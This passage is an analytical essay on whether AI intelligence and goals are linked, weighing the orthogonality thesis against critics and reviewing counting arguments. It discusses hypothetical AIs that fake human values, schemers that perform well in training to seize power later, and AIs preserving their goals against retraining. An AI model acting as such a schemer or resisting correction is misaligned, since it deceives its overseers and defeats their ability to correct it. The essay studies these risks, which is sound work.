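The forum post *orthogonality is expensive*, which summarises an essay by Beren, gives an engineering reason to expect an AI's abilities and goals to be linked. It argues that full generality is too inefficient to be the default. A system that often meets the same kinds of problem can work out a solution once and reuse it. A planner that has to serve every possible goal equally well can do this less, because a solution that saves time for one goal may be useless for another. On this view, designs trade generality against efficiency, and will separate goals from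 abilities to different degrees, with complete separation at one extreme.

This is a problem for the picture Armstrong used of an AI with an explicit utility function, as a general planner with a replaceable goal, because replacing the goal might leave the system with shortcuts for the wrong task. It is much less of a problem for the possibility claim, because a designer who wanted a paperclip maker from the start could give it shortcuts for making paperclips.

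### Loosemore's argument

Goertzel later took up an argument by another critic, Richard Loosemore, about AIs that people have taught to follow human intentions. Goertzel's essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), reproduces an exchange in which Kaj Sotala explains the argument and Loosemore makes it more precise.

Sotala imagines a programmer giving an AI harder and harder tasks. It puts a red block on a green block, turns off the lights and writes a sonnet. When the programmer asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, it answers that this wouldn't scan. It can also tell that the programmer is testing its intelligence. The programmer then tells it to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip and rewire their brains. In Sotala's version of the argument, this AI would be throwing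 away so much information about what the programmer meant that it would certainly have failed some of the earlier tests.

Loosemore thinks the example better supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the AI says it fully understands that the dopamine plan contradicts almost everything it knows about the meaning of its goal, but carries out the plan anyway because its planning module rated it as optimal. Such an AI should have behaved this way all along, writing a sonnet when the programmer asked it to move a block and moving blocks when asked to turn off the lights. A machine that kept doing this would fill its knowledge with errors. Loosemore concludes that it could not be both intelligent and unstoppable.

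This argument works against one popular story, in which a superintelligence causes a disaster by taking an instruction too literally. An AI that can discuss how a sonnet scans probably understands that people who ask for happiness don't want a dopamine drip. But an AI can understand what people mean without wanting to do it. Suppose one AI wants to do what its programmer means, and another wants the programmer to press a button marked "good". If the programmer asks for a red block to be put on a green one, both will do it, the second because that gets the button pressed. If both would pass every test, the results are no evidence about which one the programmer has built. Their behaviour would differ only when the second AI found a way to get the button pressed without doing what the programmer meant.

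Loosemore could reply that training an AI across enough varied situations leaves little room for such a motive. Whether that is true depends partly on the number and variety of the tests, and experiments on trained models are relevant to it. But a test can't show what an AI would do with powers that its makers have not yet given it.

Goertzel says he does not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning, and offers a more careful version, the Value Learning Thesis. It concerns a system that people teach human values, with reasonable consistency and through real interactions, as it grows from below human level to human level. The system must also have few computing resources beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask. Goertzel thinks such a system is very likely to end up acting on human values, because having them is much easier than pretending to. Human values form a complicated network of judgments,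 and faking them would be hard in the same way that keeping many lies consistent is hard. He adds that people who live long in a foreign culture often sincerely adopt it.

The condition about resources matters because a system with spare computing power can use some of it to pretend, so the argument gets weaker as AIs become more powerful. Pretending may also take fewer resources than Goertzel supposes. An AI that serves people well already needs a detailed understanding of what they want, and it could use the same understanding to please them for some other purpose.

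Goertzel admits that his thesis may be true only of some designs, and describes it as very weakly justified from a rigorous standpoint. For superintelligence, he proposes a separate thesis that if an AGI with human-like values improves itself carefully, its values will change in much the same way as those of humans who carefully improve themselves. He expects both to end up with values radically different from today's. This doesn't worry him, since he thinks today's human values would seem archaic in a thousand years even without AGI, but a forecaster who wants to know whether a superintelligence will share her own values may find it less reassuring.

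### What makers intend and what they get

Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can still use the way an AI is built to predict its goals. Bostrom himself predicts an AI's final goals from competent design or from the human brain that engineers copied, but both predictions are conditional. The first assumes that the designers can engineer a goal system that stably pursues the goal they chose. Bostrom advises caution about the second because copying, running or enhancing the brain could easily corrupt its goals. Critics who infer an AI's goals from its makers' aims need the same conditions to hold, so they disagree with Bostrom less about whether the building process matters than about how well people will control it.

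Goals can be closely linked to the process that produced them and still differ from what that process selected for, as human evolution shows. Evolution favoured genes that led to more descendants and, as Garfinkel says, shaped human abilities and desires together. Yet many people use contraception. They want sex, affection and perhaps two children, and these desires usually led to descendants in the environment where they evolved.

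The wrong goals could also be easier to build into an AI than the right ones. In a forum discussion about machines that learn almost everything they know, one participant argued that nobody could write a goal such as making paperclips directly into such a machine. Its makers would have to specify a rough starting goal and then train the machine in just the right way, so the participant thought an accidental paperclip maximiser was pretty unlikely. But the participant thought simple goals, such as gaining as much knowledge or keeping as many options open as possible, would be much easier to specify than goals friendly to humans, and expected either of these simple goals to produce very dangerous agents.

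Markets reward goals that are useful to whoever is paying. The critic who predicted two clusters of goals named profit maximisation as one of them, and an AI that was very good at making money for a company might deceive customers or harm people who never dealt with the company. Another participant in the forum discussion was more optimistic, arguing that buyers want AIs that do particular jobs and can be switched off. Neither a democrat nor a dictator would want a superhuman ruler, and an army would not want a weapon that might attack it. This is a reasonable account of what buyers want at the start, but others replied that competition would weaken buyers' control. A trading program makes more money if it acts too fast for a person to approve each trade, and armies have similar reasons to let machines react on their own.

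Even a strong link between intelligence and goals could therefore be bad news. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes two researchers who expected opposite links. Waser argued from evolution and human history that greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation, and that friendly AI is therefore essentially inevitable. Hugo de Garis thought a vastly superhuman mind was extremely unlikely to care about benefiting humans, and pointed to how humans exploit less intelligent creatures. If either is right, the independence claim is false, but only Waser's view is reassuring.

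A more recent paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic on the grounds that it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But the scenario doesn't require that assumption. Suppose the way AI is built makes 95% of superintelligences benign, compared with half of weaker AIs. Intelligence would then be strong evidence of good goals, but one superintelligence in twenty would still lack them.

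Goertzel and Pitt claim only that developers can improve the odds of an AGI being friendly. They recommend teaching it ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keeping the early stages of its self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They hope these steps would make friendliness significantly more likely than not, but they do not think anyone can guarantee it. Their advice also assumes that design matters a great deal, so a forecaster who accepted it would still want to know whether the company building an AI had followed it.

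## The case that intelligence itself narrows the range of goals

Goertzel and Garfinkel attribute the link between an AI's goals and its abilities to how people build it, so a different method could break the link. Other critics expect a link however the AI is built, because they think great intelligence would lead it to abandon some goals. A superintelligent paperclip maker, in their view, would eventually see that paperclips aren't worth the trouble.

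### The argument from moral truth

The best-known version of this view starts from moral realism, the position that some things are good or bad whatever anyone happens to want. It has three premises:

- *Truth*: there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's goals.
- *Discovery*: a sufficiently intelligent agent would find them.
- *Motivation*: an agent that believed them would act on them.

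In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) defends all three premises. It begins with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, he would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Similarly, the blogger argues, a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

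Defenders of the thesis often reply that we can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maker. We can also imagine a mind that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but nobody expects a real superintelligence to be a creationist. The blogger is asking what would happen if people actually built something that intelligent, so the essay's target is closer to the independence claim than to Bostrom's possibility claim.

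The comparison with creationism shows that being able to imagine a mind is little evidence of how likely it is. But a mind that rejected evolution would make bad predictions about fossils and drug-resistant bacteria, and could learn from them. A paperclip maker's goal doesn't cause any bad predictions, so the paperclip maker would need some other way to discover that its goal is a mistake.

### What it costs to deny each premise

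Someone who denies the truth premise must say that the paperclip maker has not missed any fact that holds independently of everyone's attitudes, but they can still believe that some acts are wrong. Häggström doubts moral realism but says he argues about ethics almost daily, and he cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects realism and is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong.

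Denying the discovery premise means accepting that a mind far better than ours at science and mathematics could remain ignorant of moral truths, however long it thought. Bentham's Bulldog finds this odd, because an AI able to take over the world would know calculus and would know that there are no married bachelors. Those facts, like moral facts, aren't about physical objects, so the AI would presumably learn moral facts too.

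One commenter on the essay answered that intelligence might be enough to discover what is possible, if false views about that are ultimately incoherent, but that false moral views don't seem incoherent. The commenter pictured all possible beliefs as a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. On this picture, reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby centre, but nothing distinguishes the centre where the beliefs are true. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can also give us new insights. For example, someone who never found indifference to Tuesdays irrational can come to see that it is.

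If intelligence alone doesn't lead to moral truth, as the commenter holds, then people who have found it must have started in the right part of the web. The commenter accepts this and thinks we can reasonably believe that we did, but a paperclip maker with equally coherent beliefs could think the same about itself.

The discovery premise requires a superintelligence to find out what is wrong, even if its makers and their books are mistaken. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) asks a language model to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim is to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The paper argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality less well. That seems right, but the model learned from human writing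 what people consider wrong, so its answer doesn't show that a superintelligence would correct their mistakes.

Anyone who denies the motivation premise must accept that an agent could know an action is wrong and do it anyway. Clever psychopaths look like examples. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even they care about their own suffering, and that seeing why one must also care about others takes a difficult argument, which most people would lack the willpower to act on. On this view, a fully rational AI would not have that weakness. But this defines "fully rational" to include acting on moral truth, while the forecaster has learned only that the AI is very good at predicting and planning.

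Moral internalism is the view that moral judgments motivate by themselves. Dung argues that people who use it to show that a superintelligence must be moral misunderstand what it implies. In its usual form, internalism is the claim that an agent who sincerely judges an action wrong has *some* motive not to do it. This is compatible with two of Bostrom's suggestions, that stronger desires could outweigh that motive and that the agent might never make the judgment.

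*Against Coercion* (2026) has the same gap. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper points out that moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken, even by agents who have a duty to obey them. A genuine moral agent could therefore know the moral law and break it. If "genuine" means that the agent would not break it, the conclusion follows, but someone still has to show that a superintelligence would be such an agent.

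### How much the argument should move a forecaster

Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. If the thesis fails only when all three premises hold, then the other two premises have about a 59% chance of both being true, given realism. Someone who gave each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the probability of all three at 12.5%.

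The blogger uses a wager to argue for raising the probability of moral realism from 85% to 92.5%. If realism is false, the blogger gives even odds that nothing matters, in which case it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. But the wager could at most justify *acting* as if realism were true, and it can't make a machine any more likely to discover moral truths.

Suppose the forecaster thinks that half of weaker AIs treat people well, and that half of superintelligences would too unless all three premises hold. If she gives the premises a 12.5% chance of all being true, and is sure that morality tells an AI to treat people well, then learning that an AI is superintelligent should raise her estimate from 50% to about 56%. If she is only 70% confident that morality tells it to, her estimate should rise to about 53%.

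Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered what would happen if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very inefficient by that standard. Bostrom suggested devoting almost all of the accessible universe to this project and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing us were objectively good, we ought to be killed. A forecaster can agree with that and still worry that a moral superintelligence would kill her.

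Häggström and Bentham's Bulldog hold different views on the orthogonality thesis but give similar estimates of the danger from AI. Häggström, who is sceptical of the Tall Order, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at roughly 10%. Bentham's Bulldog, who gives the orthogonality thesis only even odds, puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%.

### Philosophical ability and self-improvement

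The commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft who linked self-improvement to a single goal was thinking of "philosophical ability", the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to state in formal terms. An AI with enough of this ability to keep improving itself might also decide that one goal is the right one to have.

In the discussion of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong asked why anyone should take this claim seriously. He said the same claim about "mathematical ability" would seem arbitrary, and asked what was special about philosophy.

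The commenter answered that how to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do. Humans use philosophy both to improve how they make decisions and to choose goals, while animals and existing narrow AIs do neither, so a single ability might underlie both. Philosophers also dislike arbitrariness, and might find most goals arbitrary. The commenter admitted that this left open whether enough philosophical ability would lead every agent to the same goal.

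Newcomb's problem shows why a powerful agent might need to rethink how it makes decisions. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box contains a thousand dollars. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside, and it usually gets just the thousand. If it learns about the puzzle before the prediction, it will rewrite itself to take only the closed box, so that the predictor will put the million there. But it will still take both boxes if the prediction was made before the rewrite, because the rewrite can't change what is in them.

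The commenter thought such an agent would be stuck with this half-repaired method, whereas an agent that could do philosophy might find a better one. An agent that never changed its mind for philosophical reasons might therefore be less powerful. Another participant replied that an agent with a fixed goal can still change its decision method when doing so helps it achieve that goal.

That reply seems right as far as it goes. A paperclip maker has reason to study decision theory if better decisions produce more paperclips, and it can do so without asking whether paperclips are worth making. Armstrong objected that all the philosophical progress he could see was about making better decisions given a goal, not about having better goals. He added that even if some decision methods are objectively worse than others, there need not be a best one. Some systems of mathematical axioms are contradictory,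 for example, but that doesn't mean one system is the best. Still, he granted that the commenter's argument provided a small amount of evidence.

### Is "very unlikely" justified?

Armstrong and the commenter agreed that nobody knows enough about the nature of philosophy to rule the hypothesis out. Armstrong still wanted to show that it was *very unlikely*, and the commenter objected that showing this would also take knowledge nobody has.

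The commenter had a point, because calling the hypothesis "very unlikely" is not neutral. Someone who gives it a 2% chance is 98% confident that it is false, and needs a reason for that. But a forecaster can have a reason without knowing what philosophy is. The hypothesis combines several claims, and she can be unsure about each of them and still find the combination improbable. She might give a 40% chance that self-improvement beyond some level requires philosophical ability, a 30% chance that this ability would then make agents revise their final goals, and a 20% chance that they would all settle on one goal, which gives the combination a 2.4% chance. If she instead gave each claim 60%, the combination would have a 22% chance. Nothing in the exchange shows that the lower figures are right.

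Armstrong's draft does give a reason for low figures. If all superintelligences end up with the same few goals, then every builder who wants an AI with other goals, including immoral builders, must fail to make one, even if they know about the convergence and use every trick they can to prevent it. Armstrong also thinks wording makes convergence sound more plausible than it is. "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable, but "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. He quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, which suggests that getting better at chess wouldn't give it moral goals.

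Under the commenter's hypothesis, the builders fail because they can't give the AI the ability it needs without also giving it a reason to change its goals. So their efforts are evidence against convergence only if an AI can have that ability without that reason, which Armstrong and the commenter disagreed about. With the first set of figures, there is also a 12% chance that philosophical ability is necessary and makes agents revise their goals, whether or not they all arrive at the same one. If those revisions made some goals rarer, intelligence would be evidence about goals even without full convergence.

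### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case as two premises: (1) superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises when suitably interpreted, but the first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion that AI threatens human survival doesn't follow.

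Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the AI would threaten human survival, though they accept that it could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess but has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten humanity, a chess computer would have to step outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone cuts off its electricity. They think an AI that could do this could also ask whether winning is worthwhile.

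Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program called "AlphaGo+++". People who worry about AI expect it to work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon say that this limit on its reasoning "seems to be arbitrary".

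Häggström replies that considering a claim differs from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything we can, but greater intelligence should make it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it would agree that killing all humans has "negative utility" depends on what the phrase means. If it means fewer Go victories, the claim is false in the Go example. If it means less pleasure and more suffering, the AI may well agree but have no reason to care. But noticing the threat to its electricity is part of trying to win. Häggström therefore thinks both premises can be about instrumental intelligence.

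He is right that an AI can take a wider view without questioning its final goal, and Müller and Cannon's own examples support him. They compare a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general has changed her plan but still wants to win the war. In their other example, an adult lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. The adult has considered more than winning the game, but she already cared about the child.

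But Häggström's reply doesn't show that an AI would never question its final goal. Müller and Cannon say that their opponents could rescue the argument by assuming either that no goal is better than any other, which denies the truth premise, or that an AI could have moral insight without being moved by it, which denies the motivation premise. Häggström accepts that if the Tall Order holds, most of his reasoning about goals fails. So anyone who relies on the distinction between two kinds of intelligence still has to address the argument about moral truth.

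### Goal preservation

Häggström expects an AI to keep its final goal mainly because it would use that goal to judge any proposed replacement. He imagines a paperclip-making AI considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for deciding is the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by becoming a conservationist, it will keep its goal. An AI devoted to ecosystems would refuse to switch to paperclips for the same reason, and more intelligence would only make each AI better at predicting what it would lose by switching.

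Exceptions include Miller and colleagues' cases in which other agents reward or threaten an AI because of its goals. Even then, the AI gives up its old goal because doing so serves that goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and realise that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it switched for this reason, its goal had really been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise them. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like maximising paperclips, which is false if the Tall Order holds.

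If switching goals always shows that the AI had a different goal from the start, no observation could count against goal preservation. Goal preservation would follow from the definition of a final goal, and the forecaster would still need to know whether real AIs have final goals in this strict sense.

An AI could also lose a goal it wants to keep. It might make mistakes when it rewrites itself, or its developers might retrain it. One participant in the discussion of *General purpose intelligence* said that a major part of the research at MIRI, the later name of the institute Muehlhauser ran, was about keeping a self-improving AI's goals stable. Researchers would hardly need to work on this if stability came automatically with intelligence.

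### Agents without a settled goal

The argument that an agent will preserve its goals is most convincing when the agent knows exactly what it wants. The commenter with the philosophical-ability hypothesis doubted that humans do, since we have habits and vague values expressed in ordinary language but no clear ranking of possible worlds. The commenter argued that nobody thinks "I should keep my goal instead of avoiding arbitrariness", and that it isn't clear what it would mean to keep such vague goals while becoming more intelligent. They suggested that evolution might almost always produce agents like us, who can get real goals only by doing philosophy.

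Another participant thought that humans do have goals but pursue them inconsistently. This participant suspected that we philosophise about what to want because we can't see our own goals clearly, and that looking for a universal goal is one way this philosophising goes wrong. Häggström similarly suggests that our flexibility about goals may be a sign of confusion, not of greater intelligence.

Even if that is true of humans, it doesn't protect the goals of a confused AI. Suppose an AI cares about honesty and kindness, and has never considered what to do when they conflict. It can't use its present goal to choose between "honesty first" and "kindness first", because that goal doesn't rank them. It has to choose somehow, and more thought could affect which it chooses. So the usual argument for goal preservation doesn't apply to the undecided part of its goals.

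Such agents would not necessarily end up with the same goals. The participant who thought humans have goals pointed out that an agent might care about features of its own goal system, such as whether its goals are consistent. It would then probably change itself until it reached a stable set of goals. There are likely to be many stable sets, so agents that started with different vague goals could remove every inconsistency and still disagree.

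Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path can end almost anywhere, but if the Tall Order holds, all paths end at the one true morality. There could also be a limited number of end points. Developers would then have to find out which ones are good and start the AI close enough to reach one of them. In that case, if more intelligent AIs had travelled further along their paths, an AI's intelligence would be evidence about its goals, even if none of the end points was moral truth.

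### Values in evolved and trained minds

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen, gives a reason for linking intelligence to values that does not depend on moral truth. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry knows from the taste that the berry is bad, without first forming a neutral description of it and then calculating the chances of being poisoned.

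Heylighen thinks any intelligence in the real world needs values of this kind to decide what deserves its attention. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, far too many to examine. The real world offers even more possibilities. He concludes that an agent whose values were separate from its knowledge would be overwhelmed, and that one obsessed with paperclips would be too inflexible to conquer the world.

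But the chess example undermines this conclusion. Chess programs can't examine every sequence of moves either, so they need ways to spot promising positions. These only have to help them win at chess. A paperclip maker would likewise need ways to notice what matters for making paperclips, such as cheap steel and power cuts. Values would therefore shape its knowledge throughout, but they wouldn't have to be human values.

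Heylighen's argument does count against an agent having a single, simple final goal. Animals don't work out how each action affects their survival, because it is quicker to fear heights and enjoy sugar. An efficient paperclip maker might similarly develop a direct dislike of rust. If it avoided rust even when no paperclips were at stake, it would have a second final goal. Limited computing power may therefore push intelligent agents towards having many goals, as humans do, but this gives no reason to expect kindness to be one of them.

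Heylighen says that present AI systems did not acquire values the way organisms did. They don't have to keep themselves alive, and he believes they have no drives of their own. They absorb human values because they learn to predict human writing. A language model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with a condemnation, since people usually do. He thinks there is no chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will suggest using human flesh, because the texts it learned from make this an absurd continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

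If Heylighen is right about how these models get their values, the link depends on what people wrote and what developers trained the models to do. This supports the view that how an AI is built shapes its goals, but not the claim that intelligence would shape them however the AI was built. He also says that a model's goals come from its users, and that developers must train it to refuse requests from criminals and to avoid unethical steps, such as blackmail, when it helps well-meaning people. If a company trained an equally capable model on the letters of successful swindlers and rewarded it for deceiving people, his account gives no reason to expect its intelligence to make it honest.

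## Whether a large space of possible goals gives a probability

People who expect a superintelligence to be dangerous often argue from the number of goals it could have. They say that almost any goal is possible and very few leave room for human beings, so an AI whose design nobody knows will almost certainly have a goal that doesn't. People who agree about which goals are possible disagree about whether this conclusion follows.

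The inference needs the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The principle works well for dice, giving each face a probability of 1/6. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 AI Optimists blog essay, Belrose and Pope object that it works there only because people make dice to behave that way. A falling die turns through a continuous range of orientations, and if it were equally likely to come to rest in any of them, it would often end up on an edge or a corner. The principle can also give any event a probability of 50% if the only outcomes listed are that it happens and that it doesn't.

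### A random chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found a case where the principle gives three answers to one question. Draw a circle of radius r, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? A chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within r/2 of the centre, but the probability of that depends on how someone draws the chord:

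- *Random endpoints.* Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if the second point falls on the far arc. The probability is 1/3.
- *Random distance.* Pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than the side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
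- *Random midpoint.* Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord. The chord is longer than the side if the point lies in an inner circle of radius r/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something different as equally likely, and the question gives no reason to prefer one method. Once someone specifies how they will draw the chord, there is a single right answer.

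A forecaster who tries to pick a "random" goal has the same problem. If she divides goals into friendly and unfriendly and gives the two groups equal weight, the AI has a 1/2 chance of being friendly. If she divides them into friendly, indifferent and hostile, the chance falls to 1/3. She could also write every goal as a long string of zeros and ones and treat all the strings as equally likely. If a string describes a friendly goal only when 20 particular bits have the right values, the chance is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. The chance changes with how she describes the possible goals, even though she has learned nothing more about AI.

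The probability that the principle gives to intelligence and goals being independent also depends on how the options are divided. If the options are "a link" and "no link", the principle gives independence a probability of 50%. If they are "no link", "a link that favours people" and "a link that harms them", the probability is a third. If every strength of correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, the probability that the correlation is exactly zero is zero. So the principle can't justify confidence that intelligence and goals are independent. Someone who holds only the default claim is in a better position, because she can start from any of the principle's figures for friendliness and leave it unchanged when she learns how intelligent the AI is.

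### Proteins and minds

A large number of possibilities can make a low probability look authoritative. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments from the size of the space of possible minds, such as Yudkowsky's, to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids, note that hardly any of them do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could never have found a useful one. But evolution keeps what works and alters it slightly instead of drawing sequences at random, and working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution can get from one to the other fairly easily, although neither would ever assemble by chance.

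Gyges argues that AI developers also search near what they already have, using data that people produced. This gives the search a direction, though it could still be a bad one. Gyges also calls the counting argument the core of the case for AI doom. That overstates its role, since Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that he relied more on other arguments.

### Counting the AIs that pass training

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) avoids part of this objection by counting only AIs that would do well in training. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that tend to improve its score. Carlsmith worries that this could produce a "schemer", an AI that does well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

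Suppose the developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model will score well if it wants gold coins, the reward itself, or something that almost always goes along with gold coins. These are rather specific goals. But if good behaviour in training is the way to get power, nearly any long-term goal, whether paperclips, staples or happiness, gives a schemer a reason to behave well. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well, and other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

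Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doesn't fully trust it. It treats SGD as equally likely to select any individual model that scores well, but schemers as a class may differ from other models in ways that affect which ones SGD selects. In a later exchange, Carlsmith imagines a man who ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, 33% if every cuisine is equally likely, and 62% if the two approaches are given equal weight.

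He finds a "hazy" argument more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training won't select one. He admits that this is unprincipled and informal. The mixture of restaurants and cuisines is one way to make it more precise, since the number of schemers then raises their probability without determining it. Taking other considerations into account as well, he estimates that a goal-directed model that understands its situation has about a 25% chance of scheming after standard training.

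Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large difference in numbers. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal that scores well, and each training step can halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 steps could offset the imbalance, and a very large training run might have more than a million. However, these steps help only if training can distinguish schemers from other models. If both get exactly the same score, the score doesn't lead SGD to favor either. He hopes schemers will score slightly worse because they have to put effort into working out how to serve their hidden goals.

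If the counting argument is right, the independence claim is probably false. A weak AI that wants paperclips doesn't know it is in training, so it goes after paperclips, scores badly, and SGD changes its goal. An AI clever enough to scheme would give the right answers and might keep its goal. Training would then filter the goals of weak systems more strictly than those of strong ones, and learning that an AI was highly intelligent would be evidence that its goals were bad.

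### Why don't networks just memorise?

Belrose and Pope answer Carlsmith with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A network overfits when it does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones, like a pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's exam. A network must compute a fairly specific function to get new examples right, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. On this argument, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to produce one.

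They apply this to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who used only 992 problems to train a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If every way of filling in the remaining answers were equally likely, the network would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts. In fact, such networks learn to solve problems that weren't in their training data.

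Neural networks can also overfit. According to Belrose and Pope, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to be almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks' parameters were usually quite close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments are worthless here, and they put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

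The parallel shows that outnumbering the alternatives isn't enough to make a kind of outcome likely. One commenter on the essay replied that it should count parameter settings instead of functions, because SGD chooses parameters. More settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. Addition follows a short rule, unlike a table of random answers, so counting settings could correctly predict that networks learn to add. But a defender of Carlsmith's argument would then have to show that most high-scoring settings produce schemers, and nobody knows how to count those settings.

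Carlsmith replies instead that before anyone had tested large networks, it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, and many researchers did expect it. They were wrong, but that doesn't show they reasoned badly from what they knew. He also asks what his critics would use in place of the principle of indifference. If a town has 1,000 inhabitants and one of them is a murderer, it seems right to give each a probability of about 0.1% of being the murderer, although nobody designed the town to work like a die.

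He also doubts that SGD's success at addition tells us much about scheming. If Bob lives in a city with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and he played golf last week, we learn that he likes golf, but not much about what he eats. A schemer would also do well on new problems, because it would understand them and want to look good.

Still, the evidence about overfitting should weaken the counting argument somewhat. Suppose a forecaster thinks SGD is equally likely to produce the more numerous kind of model 90% of the time or 10% of the time. She starts with a 50% chance of a schemer. If the same tendency governs both overfitting and scheming, learning that a network didn't overfit should lower this to 18%. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the two cases are related, it should fall to 34%. So it is an exaggeration to say that the counting argument provides "no evidence".

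Belrose and Pope also consider a restricted principle of indifference from the philosopher Michael Huemer. If one variable explains another, he would apply the principle only to the first, or to something more fundamental. This could justify counting goals if goals explain an AI's behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that goals don't explain behaviour, because "goal" is only our label for certain patterns of behaviour. Carlsmith finds that hard to accept, since he books a flight to New York because he wants to go there. But even if he is right, Huemer's rule doesn't support counting goals. An AI's training explains its goals, so the forecaster should start with possible kinds of training and work out how likely each goal is.

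### Random DNA and legs

In a 2026 forum discussion of counting arguments, one participant argued that Bertrand's paradox changes little. Although there may be no single correct way to measure the space of goals, the participant said, friendly goals are rare under almost any measure that doesn't build in very specific information about friendliness. The participant imagined every possible setting of a gigantic neural network's parameters and claimed that, of the settings that produce a superintelligence, a vanishingly small fraction would produce a friendly one.

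This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 1/2. Anyone who gives equal weight to "friendly" and "unfriendly" has singled out friendliness. The same method would give a 1/2 chance that a superintelligence will devote itself to building anime cat-girls, to use the participant's example.

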